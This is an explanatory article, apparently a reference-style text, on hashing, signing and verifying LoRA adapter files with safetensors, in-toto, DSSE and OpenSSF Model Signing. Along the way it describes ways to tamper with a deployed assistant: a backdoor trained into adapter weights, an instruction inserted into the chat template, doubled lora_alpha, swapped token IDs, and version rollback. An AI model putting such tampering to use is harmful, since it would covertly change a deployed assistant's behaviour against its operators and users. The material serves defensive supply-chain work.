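# Signing and provenance records for model adapter files

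## Adapters, digests, signatures and the claims they carry

An adapter is a small file of trained weights that changes how a large language model behaves without changing the model's own weights. Companies use adapters to fit one shared model to many jobs, and they can update a deployed assistant by swapping adapter files. Signing and provenance records let someone establish afterwards which file was in use, where it came from and who approved it.

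Signing and provenance records for adapters use the tools of ordinary software distribution: cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, certificates, and signed statements called attestations. Reviewers depend far more on records of a file's origin when it contains weights rather than code, because they can read a software patch and object to a specific line, but can't detect a learned behavior, such as following a particular refund policy, by reading several million numbers.

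### Low-rank adapters

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. A layer receives a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W and so produces a second complete model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left W frozen and trained only a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but training changes only A and B. The constant α scales the correction, so doubling it doubles the change that the same A and B make to the layer. Hu and colleagues start training with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base.

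The serving software can compute Wx and (α/r)BAx separately and add the results, so W never has to change, on disk or in memory. An operator can therefore keep A and B in a separate file, replace that file while the base stays loaded, or remove it to restore the original model. The operator can also fold BA into W and ship the merged matrix, but then the adapter is no longer a separate file. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 GB to about 35 MB by using rank 4 on two matrices per layer. At that size, a hundred adapted versions need about 354 GB in total, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

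In the original LoRA paper, Hu and colleagues used "adapter" only for an older method that inserts extra layers into the model, and they presented LoRA as its rival. The word now has a broader meaning and most often refers to a LoRA file.

### The running example

The example used here is invented. It is version 7 of a customer-support adapter for a base model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096 (the length of the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer). The trainer chose rank 16 and adapted the query and value projections, two of the matrices in each layer's attention step, where the model relates each piece of text to the others. Both projections take 4,096 numbers, but the query projection returns 4,096 while the value projection returns 1,024, because groups of query heads share a value head.

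These dimensions are those of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a model dimension of 4,096 and 8 key/value heads for the 8B version. *AQUA* (2025) gives the width of each head in Llama 3.1 8B as 128, so the 8 key/value heads have a combined width of 1,024.

An adapter holds r × (inputs + outputs) parameters for each matrix it adapts. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives this formula, which follows from the shapes of A and B.

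| Matrix | Inputs → outputs | Parameters in the base | Parameters in the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 |
| Value projection | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 16 × 5,120 = 81,920 |
| Both, one layer | | 20,971,520 | 212,992 |
| Both, 32 layers | | 671,088,640 | 6,815,744 |

At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, version 7's parameters take up 13,631,488 bytes, or about 13.6 MB. The base model takes up about 16 GB, more than a thousand times as much. The adapter file is slightly larger than its parameters alone because safetensors, the usual format, adds a short header. An ordinary laptop can hash the file in well under a second, so speed is not a good reason to skip checking an adapter each time it loads.

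### Digests

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one bit anywhere in an adapter file produces a new digest with no visible relation to the old one. Different files with the same digest must exist, because there are far more possible files than digests, so security depends on nobody being able to find them.

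The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains on its *Hash Functions* page how hard it must be to find different inputs with the same digest. Collision resistance means that it is computationally infeasible to find any two such inputs. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular input, it is computationally infeasible to find a different one with the same digest.

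Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance protect against different attackers. An outsider who breaks into the model store after the company has signed version 7 has to match an existing digest, which takes a second preimage. The contractor who trains the adapter can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest before anybody signs anything, submit the harmless one for approval, and deploy the other. He needs only a collision, which is easier to find because any matching pair will do.

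NIST measures a hash function's strength in bits, where n bits means an attack takes roughly 2ⁿ operations. SHA-256 has 128 bits of strength against collisions and 256 − L(M) bits against second preimages, where L(M) is the base-2 logarithm of the file's length in 512-bit blocks. The weights of version 7 fill 212,992 such blocks, so L(M) is about 17.7 and the strength against second preimages is about 238 bits. Both attacks would take far more computation than any attacker has. SHA-1, an older function, has less than 80 bits of strength against collisions, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. An auditor who finds an adapter identified only by a SHA-1 digest should treat the contractor's trick as possible.

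A matching digest proves that a file is unchanged only if the person checking it got the expected digest from a source they trust. An attacker who can replace a file on a server can often replace the digest printed beside it. In *Signing is for the bad days*, an essay about software registries, Nesbitt (2026) adds that a hash a developer pinned last month shows that the bytes have not changed since then, but not that they were the right bytes in the first place.

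### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature ties a digest to whoever holds a particular key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes the procedure. The signatory has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The signatory's software hashes the message and computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient hashes their own copy of the message and verifies the signature using the digest and the public key. Verification fails if even one bit of the message has changed, or if a different private key made the signature.

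Verifying a signature requires no secret, so the recipient can give a third party everything needed to repeat the check. NIST calls this non-repudiation, meaning that the signatory cannot easily deny the signature later. Even years after signing, an auditor can verify the signature on version 7 without taking the operator's word for it.

All of this shows that some holder of the private key signed these bytes, but not who the holder is. As NIST points out, a stranger could make a valid key pair, sign a document with it and pass the signature off as the US President's. A certificate links the key to an identity. The definitions in NIST's *certificate* glossary entry describe it as a set of data that contains an owner's identity and public key and is signed by a trusted party, the certification authority. It can also include a validity period. A certificate is convincing only to people who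 trust the authority.

The certified identity can be an automated build job instead of a person. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes Sigstore, a signing system that lets a publisher authenticate through an existing account, which can belong to such a job. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a transparency log. An auditor who needs to know which manager gave approval may therefore find that a valid signature identifies only a script.

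Any such scheme has two weaknesses. First, someone who copies the private key can make signatures that verify exactly as the owner's do, so the signatures alone will not reveal the theft. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* describes a case in which someone uses a phone maker's stolen key to sign a malicious update for one targeted user. Signing gives the company no way to see that this has happened. Second, NIST does not expect the algorithms in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer, which matters if the records must still serve as proof decades from now.

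### Attestations and the three kinds of claim

If version 7 arrives with a valid signature from the head of the support team, the signature alone doesn't show whether she trained it, tested it, or approved its release. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a widely used framework for software supply chains, explains that the signer and verifier must agree beforehand on what a signature means, and that each additional meaning needs another set of keys.

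An attestation records what the signer is claiming about an artifact. Its subject identifies the artifact, usually by digest, and its predicate contains the claim. An envelope holds this statement and its signature. The head of support can therefore use the same key to sign "I tested this file" and "this file may go live" without the two claims being confused. SLSA distinguishes these attestations from remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence about the software running on it.

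In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, sorts the possible claims by kind. Each kind of claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

- An integrity claim states that a model has a given digest. For the example: the file with this SHA-256 value is support adapter version 7, as attested by the training team.
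- A provenance claim states that a given process made the model from given inputs. For the example: this training script produced version 7 from this base model and this set of past support conversations, as attested by the training pipeline.
- A property claim states anything else about the model. CoSAI's own illustration is a test score on a benchmark.

Approval to deploy has to go under property claims, though it fits a little awkwardly because it is a decision and can't be right or wrong in the way a benchmark score can. The useful check is whether the person who gave the approval had the authority to do so.

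The 2024 backdoor in xz, a compression tool, shows why integrity and provenance need separate records. The script that activated the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the project's source repository, because the attacker, a trusted maintainer, added it while assembling the archive by hand. An integrity claim over that archive would still have verified. Nesbitt notes that a signed rule requiring the archive to match the tagged source would have caught the addition. The equivalent check for an adapter is much harder because the weights have no readable source to compare against, so somebody would have to repeat the training run.

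### Who made the claim, and whether it is true

Verifying a signature establishes who made a claim and that the wording has not changed since. Establishing that the claim is true requires other evidence. A signing algorithm processes only bytes, so it produces an equally valid signature for "trained only on conversations whose customers consented" whether or not any customer did.

CoSAI bases its advice on this limit and calls the arrangement the claimant model. The user of a model decides whether to trust the identity behind a claim, then validates the signature, and only then relies on the content. If the claim proves false, the user trusts that identity less in future. transparency.dev adds the role of verifier, for anyone who can catch a false claim.

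One short statement can need several verifiers. In an example from Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, a phone maker signs a manifest containing only a hash and a version number. Whoever installs the update relies on the hash being correct, the version number being unique, and the software working without known security holes. The maker's own security team can check the hash and version against its records, but a security company is needed to analyse the update for malware. The same applies to version 7 of the adapter. Anybody with the file can recompute its digest, but finding out whether two different files have gone out as version 7 requires the full list of releases, and finding out whether the adapter quotes the right refund period requires testing.

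CoSAI mostly keeps to this, conceding that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But it also writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which nothing in the mechanism supports. If anything, non-repudiation makes them easier to hold liable, because a false statement with a valid signature is good evidence against whoever signed it.

### What an auditor has to establish

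Someone investigating a bad answer from the support assistant needs to know which adapter bytes ran, on which base model, what they were made from, who approved them, and when. A valid signature on version 7 establishes only part of this.

A signature does not establish which bytes a server ran. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) for signing a model's files together. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcement is still manual on the serving side, where machines download models to run them. A server can therefore run something other than the signed file in the catalogue. To establish which adapter ran, the server has to check the adapter when loading it and record the result.

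The base model needs its own evidence because A and B are corrections to one particular W. They would load without an error onto another model with matrices of the same shape, but the result would behave differently. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls for checking both the base and the adaptation parameters and cryptographically binding them together. The base developer's signature does not cover the adapter, and CoSAI wants a new signature on every derived artifact.

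"Made from what" mainly means the training data, and the tools for recording it are less developed. The same 2025 paper finds that current approaches lack efficient ways to bind attestations about training data to the resulting models. The approver is easier to record, provided that the signature belongs to a person or role with authority to approve and the statement names the approved use.

A signer can type any date into a statement, so the time has to come from a party with no stake in it, such as a timestamping service or a log. The record also needs more than one date. CoSAI distinguishes a claim made when training ends from the same claim made at publication, since an insider could alter the model in between. For version 7, the auditor would want to know when the adapter was trained, signed and approved, when each server loaded the file, and when version 8 replaced it on that server.

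## What to hash: the weight file and the settings beside it

Version 7 reaches a server as a folder containing the 13.6 MB weight file and several text files that also affect the assistant's answers. A digest protects only the bytes that went into it, so whoever signs the adapter has to decide which files to include.

### Inside a safetensors file

A tensor is a block of numbers with a shape, such as the matrix A in one layer. According to the format's documentation, docs.rs' *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header. The header follows in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and the raw numbers fill the rest of the file. The header lists each tensor's name, number type (`dtype`) and shape, and the offsets where its data starts and ends.

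The reference code, docs.rs' *tensor.rs*, includes a complete file of only 84 bytes, with one tensor in it:

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 60 | Length of the header |
| 8–67 | `{"test":{"dtype":"I32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` | A tensor named "test": 32-bit integers in two rows and two columns, in the first 16 bytes of data |
| 68–83 | Sixteen zero bytes | Four integers of four bytes each, all zero |

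Version 7 has 128 tensors: an A and a B matrix for each of two projections in each of 32 layers. The first layer's A matrix for the query projection has 16 rows and 4,096 columns at two bytes per number, so it takes up 131,072 bytes. With the long tensor names that training libraries normally use, the header is about 17 kB.

The header can also contain a free-text entry called `__metadata__`. In the GPT-2 example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation*, this entry records only that the tensors are in PyTorch's format. The example code downloads the first eight bytes of the file and then only the header. An auditor can use the same method to check the tensor names and shapes of a 16 GB base model without downloading the whole model, but reading the header does not show whether the weights are intact.

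### Loading checks and the 2023 audit

PyTorch, the framework most trainers use, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that run when someone opens it. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* explains that an attacker can disguise such a file as a model and take full control of the computer that loads it. A safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of them, so it has no instructions to run. The weights can still be harmful. If the contractor trained a backdoor into version 7, the file would load normally.

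Version 0.7.0 of the reference code also rejects any file with a header longer than 100 MB, a tensor whose shape doesn't match its number of bytes, or a gap or overlap between tensors. The last tensor must end exactly where the file ends.

Hugging Face added the end-of-file rule after a security audit that it commissioned with EleutherAI and Stability AI from the firm Trail of Bits. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, describe a five-day review by two consultants in March 2023, which found ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high. The most notable was that the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a second model in another format, so that one program would load the safetensors model and another would load the appended one. The report's PDF demonstrates the trick,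 since it is also a valid ZIP archive containing four such files. A digest does not protect against this attack, because both models are in the same file and share its digest.

Duplicate tensor names in the header cause a similar problem. Dahlgren and colleagues report that the reference library rejected a header that repeated a tensor name, while Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry and a popular Go parser uses the first. Two servers could therefore load different tensors from one correctly signed file. The documentation now forbids duplicates, but third-party parsers may still accept them. The record for version 7 should name the loading software and its version as well as the file's digest.

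Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings, sometimes only by adding a warning. For example, the library's script for converting pickle files to safetensors could run malicious code during conversion, and the fix was a warning with a confirmation prompt. EleutherAI summarises the audit as finding no critical flaw that led to arbitrary code execution. That is fair for the loader, but it makes the risk in the converter easy to overlook. Anyone converting an old adapter should do it on an isolated machine and then hash the converted file.

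The audit covers the code as of March 2023. Developers have since added number types smaller than one byte, among other changes, and Hugging Face has contributed the project to the PyTorch Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project to Secure AI Model* (2026).

### No place for a signature

Dahlgren and colleagues recommend adding a "signature" to the format. They mean a fixed marker at the start of a file that identifies its type, not a cryptographic signature.

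Safetensors has no field for a cryptographic signature. In the docs.rs code, the header can contain only `__metadata__` and tensor entries, and the library rejects anything after the last tensor. Someone could put a signature in the free-text metadata, but that would change the file the signature is supposed to cover. The signer and verifier would then need a shared rule for leaving the signature out of the hash, and the format doesn't define one. The signature therefore has to go in a separate file, as it does in OMS.

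### File digests and tensor digests

The simplest choice is one digest for the whole file. Anyone can recompute it with a standard command such as `sha256sum`, without knowing the file format. But two files with identical tensors can have different digests.

The current library pads every header with spaces to a multiple of eight bytes. If someone loads the 84-byte example file and saves the same tensor again, the header grows from 60 to 64 bytes and the file from 84 to 88. The tensor's four numbers stay the same, but the file's digest changes.

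Re-saving can change the file in two other ways. According to a comment in the reference code, earlier versions could put the tensors in a different order, so a software upgrade may move data within the file. The code also keeps the free-text metadata in a hash map, which has no fixed order, so saving a file twice with the same version can write the metadata entries in different orders. A file with a single metadata entry, like GPT-2's, avoids this reordering, but some training tools add more entries. A script in a user's Hugging Face repository can add details of the training software, and it includes a warning in a comment that metadata can change a model's hash.

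A tensor digest avoids these problems because it covers one tensor's contents, wherever they sit in the file. The hash has to include the tensor's name, number type and shape as well as its data. BF16 and F16 are both 16-bit number types, so an attacker could change the label in the header from one to the other and alter nearly every value the software reads without changing any of the data bytes. If the hash left out names, an attacker could also swap the query matrices of two layers without changing the collection of digests.

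Version 7 would need 128 tensor digests, which take up about 4 kB, not counting the names. Hashing the list of digests in a fixed order gives a single value for all the tensors.

When a file digest doesn't match, an auditor can't tell from it alone whether the file was harmlessly re-saved or a weight changed. Tensor digests distinguish the two cases and show which layers changed, but they require an exact procedure for computing them and a trustworthy program to read the file, and they don't protect the metadata. It is better to sign the file digest, since servers should load exactly the bytes the company approved, and to keep the tensor digests for investigating mismatches.

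### Hashing large models

Hashing time is negligible for the adapter but noticeable for the base model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* estimates that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which works out to 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At that speed, hashing takes 5 to 10 milliseconds for version 7's weights and 6 to 12 seconds for the 16 GB base model. The paper also estimates several minutes for a single 100 GB model, which implies a slower rate at which the base model could take half a minute. That delay is acceptable when a server starts, but a company wouldn't want to repeat it at every adapter swap.

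SHA-256 works through a file in 64-byte blocks, and each step needs the result of the previous one. Extra processor cores therefore can't speed up the hashing of a single file. Large models usually come in several files, called shards, which different cores can hash at the same time. If the base model came in four equal shards, four cores could hash it in about a quarter of the time, provided the disk could supply the data fast enough. The record would then list four digests.

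Tree hashing allows the same parallel work within one file. The software cuts the data into blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until one value, the root, remains. With blocks of 8,192 bytes, the 16 GB base has about two million blocks and 21 levels of pairing. If one block changes, the software has to recompute only that block's digest and the 21 hashes above it.

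A hash tree's root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, even when the tree uses SHA-256 at every step. The root also depends on the block size and on how the software handles an odd number of blocks. A record has to state these details, or an auditor who runs `sha256sum` will find a mismatch in an intact file.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, run tree hashing on the graphics processor (GPU), where the model itself runs. Each GPU thread hashes one 8,192-byte block. A model's layers usually end up scattered through GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi compared three ways of reading them, with GPT2-XL, a model of 1.6 billion parameters, as the largest test:

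- Copying all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory needs as much extra memory as the model itself, or 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL.
- Hashing each layer separately needs only 54 MB extra and produces a digest for every layer, but it was usually the slowest.
- Reading the layers where they are, with the help of a lookup table, also needs 54 MB and was usually the fastest.

GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. The largest speedup with tree hashing was 269-fold, for SHA-3. There is less to gain for SHA-256 because modern processors have special instructions for it. Gan and Ghodsi measured SHA-256 speedups of up to 30-fold on a workstation GPU and 52-fold on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Their baseline was a standard Python hashing library that processes the data in sequence, on a machine with 64 cores. Some of the gain may therefore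 come from the tree, which would also have helped on the ordinary processor.

Including a digest for every layer makes the signed record longer. The record is 558 bytes with one digest for the whole model, but with per-layer digests it is 12 kB for an image model with 38 layers and 294 kB for one with 932 layers. Signing takes about 9 milliseconds for the shortest record and 38 milliseconds for the longest.

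Hashing on the GPU also improves security. If the main processor checks a model and then sends it to the GPU, an attacker on the machine could change the model in between. Sentry can catch such a change because it hashes the copy already in GPU memory.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification*, also from October 2025, has the same goal and describes SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel GPUs. For a model too large for GPU memory, the software loads and hashes one chunk at a time, then builds a tree from the chunk digests. The paper claims less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but supports this with theoretical limits and general statements about scaling, not timings. The claim could hold only for data already on the GPU, because the paper lists the connection between main memory and the GPU at 32 GB per second, and just moving a gigabyte at that speed would take about 31 milliseconds.

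The paper's sample code for loading a model also leaves open the gap the design is supposed to close. It hashes the file and then opens it again to load the model, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. If the caller doesn't supply the signers' keys, the code marks the file as verified without comparing its hash with any expected value.

At 13.6 MB, version 7 needs neither system, and an auditor can reproduce an ordinary SHA-256 digest more easily.

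### The other files in the folder

PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used library for training adapters, saves the weights as `adapter_model.safetensors` and the settings as `adapter_config.json`. Trainers often save a tokenizer and a chat template in the same folder, and some models need their own Python code.

| File | What it controls | A harmful change that leaves the weight file alone |
|---|---|---|
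| Adapter configuration | Where the adapter applies, and how strongly | Doubling `lora_alpha` |
| Tokenizer files | How text becomes numbers and numbers become text | Exchanging the numbers of two words |
| Chat template | How the software joins a conversation into one text | Inserting an extra instruction |
| Python files | How the software builds and runs the model | Anything a program can do |

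The configuration contains the rank `r`, the constant α (`lora_alpha`), and the list of matrices that the adapter changes. It also has less obvious switches, such as `use_rslora`, which divides α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself. With α at 32 and rank 16, turning it on raises the scale from 2 to 8. The configuration usually names the base model too, but the name doesn't identify its exact bytes.

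A tokenizer splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. If "approved" and "declined" are each a single piece and someone swaps their numbers, the customer reads "declined" when the model outputs the number it learned for "approved". Some serving software uses the base model's tokenizer and ignores the copy in the adapter folder, so the auditor needs to know which tokenizer was used.

The chat template is a short program that combines the company's instructions and the customer's messages into the text the model receives. An attacker could add a sentence to the template promising refunds for 90 days, and the model would receive it in every conversation. To someone reading only the answers, the adapter would seem to have learned this policy in training.

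Python files are the most dangerous because they bring back the risk that safetensors removes. If the operator lets the loader run them, they can do anything the loader's account can do. Hugging Face's training software also tends to leave behind a pickle file called `training_args.bin`. The server doesn't need it, so the company should delete it before signing.

### Doubling the update without touching the weights

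Version 7's configuration sets `r` to 16 and `lora_alpha` to 32. The scale α/r is therefore 2, and each adapted matrix becomes W + 2BA. If someone changes `lora_alpha` to 64 in the configuration, the scale becomes 4 and the same A and B produce W + 4BA.

If the base model contributes 1.0 to one of the layer's output numbers for some input, and BA contributes 0.3 before scaling, the output was 1.0 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 before the edit and is 1.0 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 after it. The edit doubles the adapter's contribution to both projections in all 32 layers. The effect on the assistant's answers is harder to predict, because each layer works on the altered output of the one before. The assistant might apply the refund policy where it doesn't belong, or its writing might become incoherent.

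The edit doesn't change the weight file's digest or any of the 128 tensor digests. A GPU hash of the weights would not change either, since PEFT does not store the scale as a tensor. The configuration file stays the same size because 32 and 64 both have two digits. Only a digest that covers the configuration can reveal the change. Some tools for image models store α as a tensor in the weight file, and for their adapters the file digest is enough.

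An attacker could get the same result by leaving `lora_alpha` at 32 and doubling every number in B. That would change the weight file's digest and 64 of the 128 tensor digests, but the adapter would behave as it does with `lora_alpha` at 64. Comparing weight digests alone therefore can't establish whether two adapters behave alike.

### What the signed set must contain

The signed set must contain every file that the serving software reads from the adapter folder, with a path and digest for each. The check must fail if any file is missing, changed or added. If the company signed only the weights and configuration of version 7, an attacker could put a new chat template beside them and both signed digests would still match. An OMS manifest can list all these files under one signature.

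Some settings are stored outside the folder. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, lets the operator set an adapter's scale in its start command. The company's standing instructions to the assistant may be in a database. Changing either can affect the answers as much as editing the configuration, so the company should write both to a settings file, add that file to the folder before signing, and have the server read them from there.

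For version 7, the signed set consists of the weight file, the adapter configuration, the tokenizer files, the chat template and the settings file. It should contain no Python code, because Llama-type models load without any.

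## Signing and verifying an adapter with OpenSSF Model Signing

OMS lets the company cover all of version 7's files with one signature, stored in a separate file that works the same way for every model format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the format and a free program, `model_signing`, that creates and checks the signatures.

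In the running example, the folder `support-adapter-v7` contains the signed set, which comes to six files because the tokenizer has two. An automated release job signs them with this command:

```
model_signing sign sigstore support-adapter-v7 \
  --signature support-adapter-v7.sig --use_ambient_credentials
```

The last option makes the program sign under the job's own identity instead of asking a person to log in. The resulting file, `support-adapter-v7.sig`, holds a bundle containing an envelope, which contains a statement with a list of files.

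### The manifest and the statement

The program hashes every file in the folder and records each path with its digest in a list called the manifest. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* gives SHA-256 over whole files as the default, with BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 as alternatives. For files much larger than version 7's, the program can also hash 1 GB pieces in parallel.

The manifest then goes into a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording how people and machines produce software. Like other attestations, the statement has a subject and a predicate.

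In OMS signatures made with version 1.0 or later of the library, the predicate holds the list of files and their digests, and the only subject is the model as a whole, with one root digest. The library's documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, correctly describes a custom predicate that identifies all the parts of the model. The project's README, which Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) reproduces, instead describes the subjects as a list of paths and digests, which is wrong for these signatures. hsiangjenli, in *[tutorial] Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, describes a verification procedure consistent with the predicate layout, in which the software reads the list from the predicate, compares it with the files on disk and checks the overall digest.

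The README's wording fits an older, experimental layout. Sigstore's *Releases* lists a new payload format among the changes in version 0.3.0, and version 1.0.1 restored verification of 0.2-style signatures already in production. NVIDIA started signing its catalogue a month before version 1.0 came out, so an auditor could still find the old layout there.

For version 7, the decoded statement looks like this, with invented digests and some values shortened:

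```
{
  "_type": "…/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "support-adapter-v7",
     "digest": {"sha256": "c41e…09b7"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "…model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "serialization": {
      "method": "files",
      "hash_type": "sha256",
      "allow_symlinks": false,
      "ignore_paths": [".git", ".gitattributes", …]
    },
    "resources": [
      {"name": "adapter_config.json",
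       "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "5d20…e8f1"},
      {"name": "adapter_model.safetensors",
       "algorithm": "sha256", "digest": "a97c…3b46"},
      … four more files …
    ]
  }
}
```

The program computes the root digest by sorting the files by path, concatenating their digests as raw bytes and hashing the result. Version 7 has six 32-byte digests, so the root is the SHA-256 digest of 192 bytes. According to CoSAI, the root digest exists so that other records can refer to the whole model by a single value.

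The root digest doesn't cover the file names. If someone renamed `chat_template.jinja` to `chat_template.txt`, the order and the six digests would stay the same, and so would the root. The server would no longer find the template and might use the base model's instead. Full verification would catch the change because the signature covers the names, but comparing only the root digests would not.

The subject's name, `support-adapter-v7`, is only a label. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires software to match subjects purely by digest.

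### The envelope and the exact bytes under the signature

The next layer is a DSSE envelope (short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope). It contains the statement in base64, a way of writing arbitrary bytes as plain text, together with the statement's type and the signature. The signing key doesn't sign the base64 text, or the statement by itself. It signs a string called the pre-authentication encoding, or PAE. If version 7's statement is 1,500 bytes long, the string is:

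```
DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 1500 {"_type": …}
```

The number 28 is the length of the type in bytes, and 1500 is the length of the statement. Single spaces separate the parts, and the statement's exact bytes come last, so the whole string is 1,544 bytes long. With an ordinary elliptic-curve key, the library signs this string and stores the signature in base64, as hsiangjenli describes.

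Including the type prevents an attacker from presenting the signed bytes as a different kind of document. The lengths fix where each part begins and ends. The verifier checks the signature before interpreting the JSON, so it doesn't matter that JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. However, an auditor must keep the original signature file. If she keeps only a re-indented copy of the statement, the signature will no longer verify, even though the content is the same.

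### The bundle

The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, a JSON file that combines the envelope with the material needed to check the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) lists this material for each signing method. It is the public key if the signer used an ordinary key, the chain of certificates leading to the authority if they used a certificate, and a certificate plus the details of a transparency log entry if they signed through Sigstore. OMS uses the same bundle format even if Sigstore had no part in the signing.

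An attacker who signs a harmful adapter can put their own public key in the bundle, so the verifier has to get the trusted key, root certificate or expected identity from outside the bundle. Since version 1.1.0, the program has matched the verifier's public key against an identifier in the bundle, and it warns about older bundles that contain the raw key.

Anyone can read the signed statement without the signing software. Red Hat gives a command for this, here with version 7's file name:

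```
cat support-adapter-v7.sig | jq .dsseEnvelope.payload -r | base64 -d | jq .
```

This only displays the statement. It doesn't verify anything.

### Verification, step by step

To check a signature made through Sigstore, the verifier supplies the folder, the signature file, the identity that should have signed it and the provider that vouches for that identity:

```
model_signing verify support-adapter-v7 \
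  --signature support-adapter-v7.sig \
  --identity "$IDENTITY" --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

**Expected identity.** For a person, the identity is usually an email address. For a job on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks, it consists of the repository, the workflow file and the branch. The verifier also has to name the identity provider, because two providers could vouch for the same address. Anyone with a Google account can get a certificate from Sigstore, so a valid signature means little until the verifier checks that the identity is the one it expects. In docs.rs' *sigstore_verify/verify.rs*, part of a separate verifier written in Rust, the expected identity is an optional setting, so the programmer has to decide whether to check it.

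The program checks the certificate and log entry, then the signature over the PAE string. Only then does it read the manifest and confirm that the listed digests produce the root digest. A failure at this stage means something is wrong with the signature file or the expected identity, because the program hasn't yet read the adapter.

To detect missing or changed files, the program hashes the folder again, using the settings in the signed statement, and compares the new manifest with the signed one. In Red Hat's demonstration with IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, deleting `config.json` causes verification to fail with "Signature mismatch". Since version 1.1.0, the error message has included details of what caused the mismatch.

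**Added files.** An extra file also makes verification fail, unless the verifier uses `--ignore_unsigned_files`, which was also added in version 1.1.0. That option is dangerous for an adapter because an attacker could add any optional file that the serving software looks for. NVIDIA's *signing agent skills*, which covers signed folders of instructions for AI agents, says verification should fail if anyone adds unsigned files after signing.

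The strict rule causes a problem if the company saves later records, such as an approval statement, in the adapter folder, because they count as added files. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean discusses how the model signature should relate to such records. In December 2025, ralphbean submitted a change that would leave them out of the signature by default, but version 1.1.1 is older than that proposal. The company can avoid the problem by keeping version 7's other records in a separate folder.

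**Ignored paths.** By default, the program skips the Git and GitHub paths `.git/`, `.gitattributes`, `.github/` and `.gitignore`. The signer can exclude other paths, and excluding a folder excludes everything in it. If the release job excluded `chat_template.jinja`, verification would succeed even if an attacker replaced the template. Since version 1.1.0, the signed statement has listed exclusions in `ignore_paths`, and the program can apply them automatically during verification. An auditor should therefore read this list before relying on a successful result. The verifier can also add exclusions, so the server should log the full verification command as well as its outcome.

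**Symbolic links.** A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file stored elsewhere. The program stops with an error if it finds one, unless the user allows links. Hugging Face's download cache uses links by default, so the error doesn't necessarily mean tampering. If the user allows links, the program hashes the files they point to, which may be outside the folder and open to other users of the machine. Copying the real files into a plain folder and verifying that folder is safer.

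Verification can also succeed on the wrong version. If an attacker replaces the version 7 folder and its signature with the version 6 folder and signature, every check passes, because the company did sign version 6. The checks still pass if the folder is renamed `support-adapter-v7`. To detect the swap, the server has to compare either the root digest or a signed version number with the value expected for version 7.

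In version 1.0, the command-line program could report success and return a success exit code after a failed verification. Sigstore fixed this in version 1.0.1. Auditors therefore can't treat a log entry from version 1.0 as evidence that the adapter passed, but anyone who still has the files and the signature can repeat the check.

### Choosing a key

OMS accepts several kinds of key, and the choice affects what a thief could do and what an auditor could establish years later.

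| Key | Whom the verifier must trust | What a thief can do | What an auditor can check after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | Whoever supplied the public key, and whoever guards the private key | Sign any adapter, with any claimed date, until every verifier stops accepting the key | The signature, given a trustworthy copy of the public key, but not the date |
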